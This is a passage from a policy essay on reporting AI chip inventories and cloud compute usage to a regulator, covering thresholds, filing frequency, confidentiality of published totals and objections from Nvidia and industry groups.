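Reporting chip stocks would reveal errors that sales totals can't. Suppose a cloud firm starts the quarter with 40,000 chips, receives 12,000, resells 3,000 and retires 500. It should finish with 48,500. If it reports 47,000, it would have to explain 1,500 missing chips. If its supplier reports shipping 13,000, another 1,000 are either in transit or lost.

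A reporting law would clear up some of the cases that confuse outside analysts. A seller's report would list Amazon's Trainium2 chips under Amazon, but the operator's report would show Anthropic using them. Serial numbers would keep a regulator from counting a resold chip more than once. Google would have to report the chip-hours its own AI lab uses, which no outside bill records. The duty to report should apply to whoever runs the site, whatever the contract, because otherwise the law might not cover Anthropic's leased hardware.

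Customers could still split their purchases. A developer that rented 6,000 H100s from each of six cloud firms would have 36,000, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days if it could link the chips. But each firm would see a customer below the cautious cut-off of 8,000 H100e.

Operators would therefore have to report much smaller customers, perhaps all those with more than 1,000 H100e. A customer at that threshold would spend about $17.5 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. The regulator could then add up the six accounts by ultimate parent.

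The return would also have to be filed much faster than its antibiotic counterpart. A 90-day run that began on 1 January would end before a return for the first quarter was due. Monthly returns, due two weeks after each month, would show the customer's January chip-hours by mid-February.

The least reliable entry in a report would be what the compute was used for, which would be as hard to check as American drug companies' estimates of sales by animal species. A cloud customer could describe a training run as inference. Power and network records might expose a crude lie, but the report would usually give only an upper limit on the size of a training run. It would have shown that OpenAI's compute grew in 2025, but not that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

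### What the regulator could publish

Even a national total of chip sales could reveal a trade secret, because Nvidia's share is so large. According to estimates in Voronoi's chart, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together sold about 4.38 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. A total for four companies would pass the FDA's three-seller test. But Google could subtract its own 976,000 and work out that Nvidia had sold at most 3.41 million, only 15 percent above the chart's estimate of 2.96 million for Nvidia.

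Publishing a rounded total would probably do little harm, since Epoch AI can already estimate it about as precisely from Nvidia's published revenue. Customer records are much more sensitive because they could reveal a developer's plans. A regulator could keep those records confidential and publish the rounded total and the number of organisations with enough chips for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders could then at least ask whether the number of developers filing under California's law looked plausible.

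### Objections and replies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad is stronger evidence that basic location checks are feasible, but it doesn't show that they can stop a determined smuggler.

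Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, also raised a security objection in August 2025, arguing that kill switches or back doors in chips would give hackers a way to attack them. This is a good argument against remote shutdown, but a supplier can file a report without access to the chip, and a location check needs only a signed reply from it. The objection applies more strongly to Foster's next plan, a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

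Nvidia's public position has since softened. It now says it trusts Congress and the administration to decide which chips, and how many, may go to countries of concern, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). It said this days before its chief executive testified to the Senate about export controls, so it had good reason to sound cooperative.

In May 2025, BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the Biden administration. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance* (2025) reports that the bureau cited burdens on industry, friction with trading partners and harm to innovation. A reporting law would require records without making anyone wait for permission, and large sellers and cloud firms already keep most of these records for billing and warranties. The volume is manageable too. Designers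 had sold about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, while the DEA's opioid database recorded hundreds of millions of shipments in seven years. Serial-number reporting would be harder for small resellers, whose reports a registry would need most.

Sastry and colleagues, who support monitoring compute, warn that it could expose commercial secrets, intrude on privacy and give too much power to whoever controls it. The 2024 BIS proposal would have kept reports confidential under the Defense Production Act. Limiting reports to companies with large accounts, and excluding data, code and model parameters, would also protect most cloud users. But a central list of every large cluster and its location would be valuable to spies, and confidentiality rules can't remove that risk.

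Suppliers outside the jurisdiction may not file. Huawei accounted for about 3 percent of the compute in Voronoi's chart, so its absence would hardly affect a world total, but it would make an estimate for China unreliable. American export rules still apply to American chips abroad, even inside foreign-made machines. Other governments can also collect records from the data centres on their territory. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If Malaysia collects serial numbers and shares them, American officials could compare them with Nvidia's shipments.

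Better records also help only if an agency is willing to use them. According to *New York Times* reporting that Lau and colleagues summarise, Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. If the agency published how many discrepancies it found in the returns and how many it had resolved, Congress could see whether anyone was following them up.
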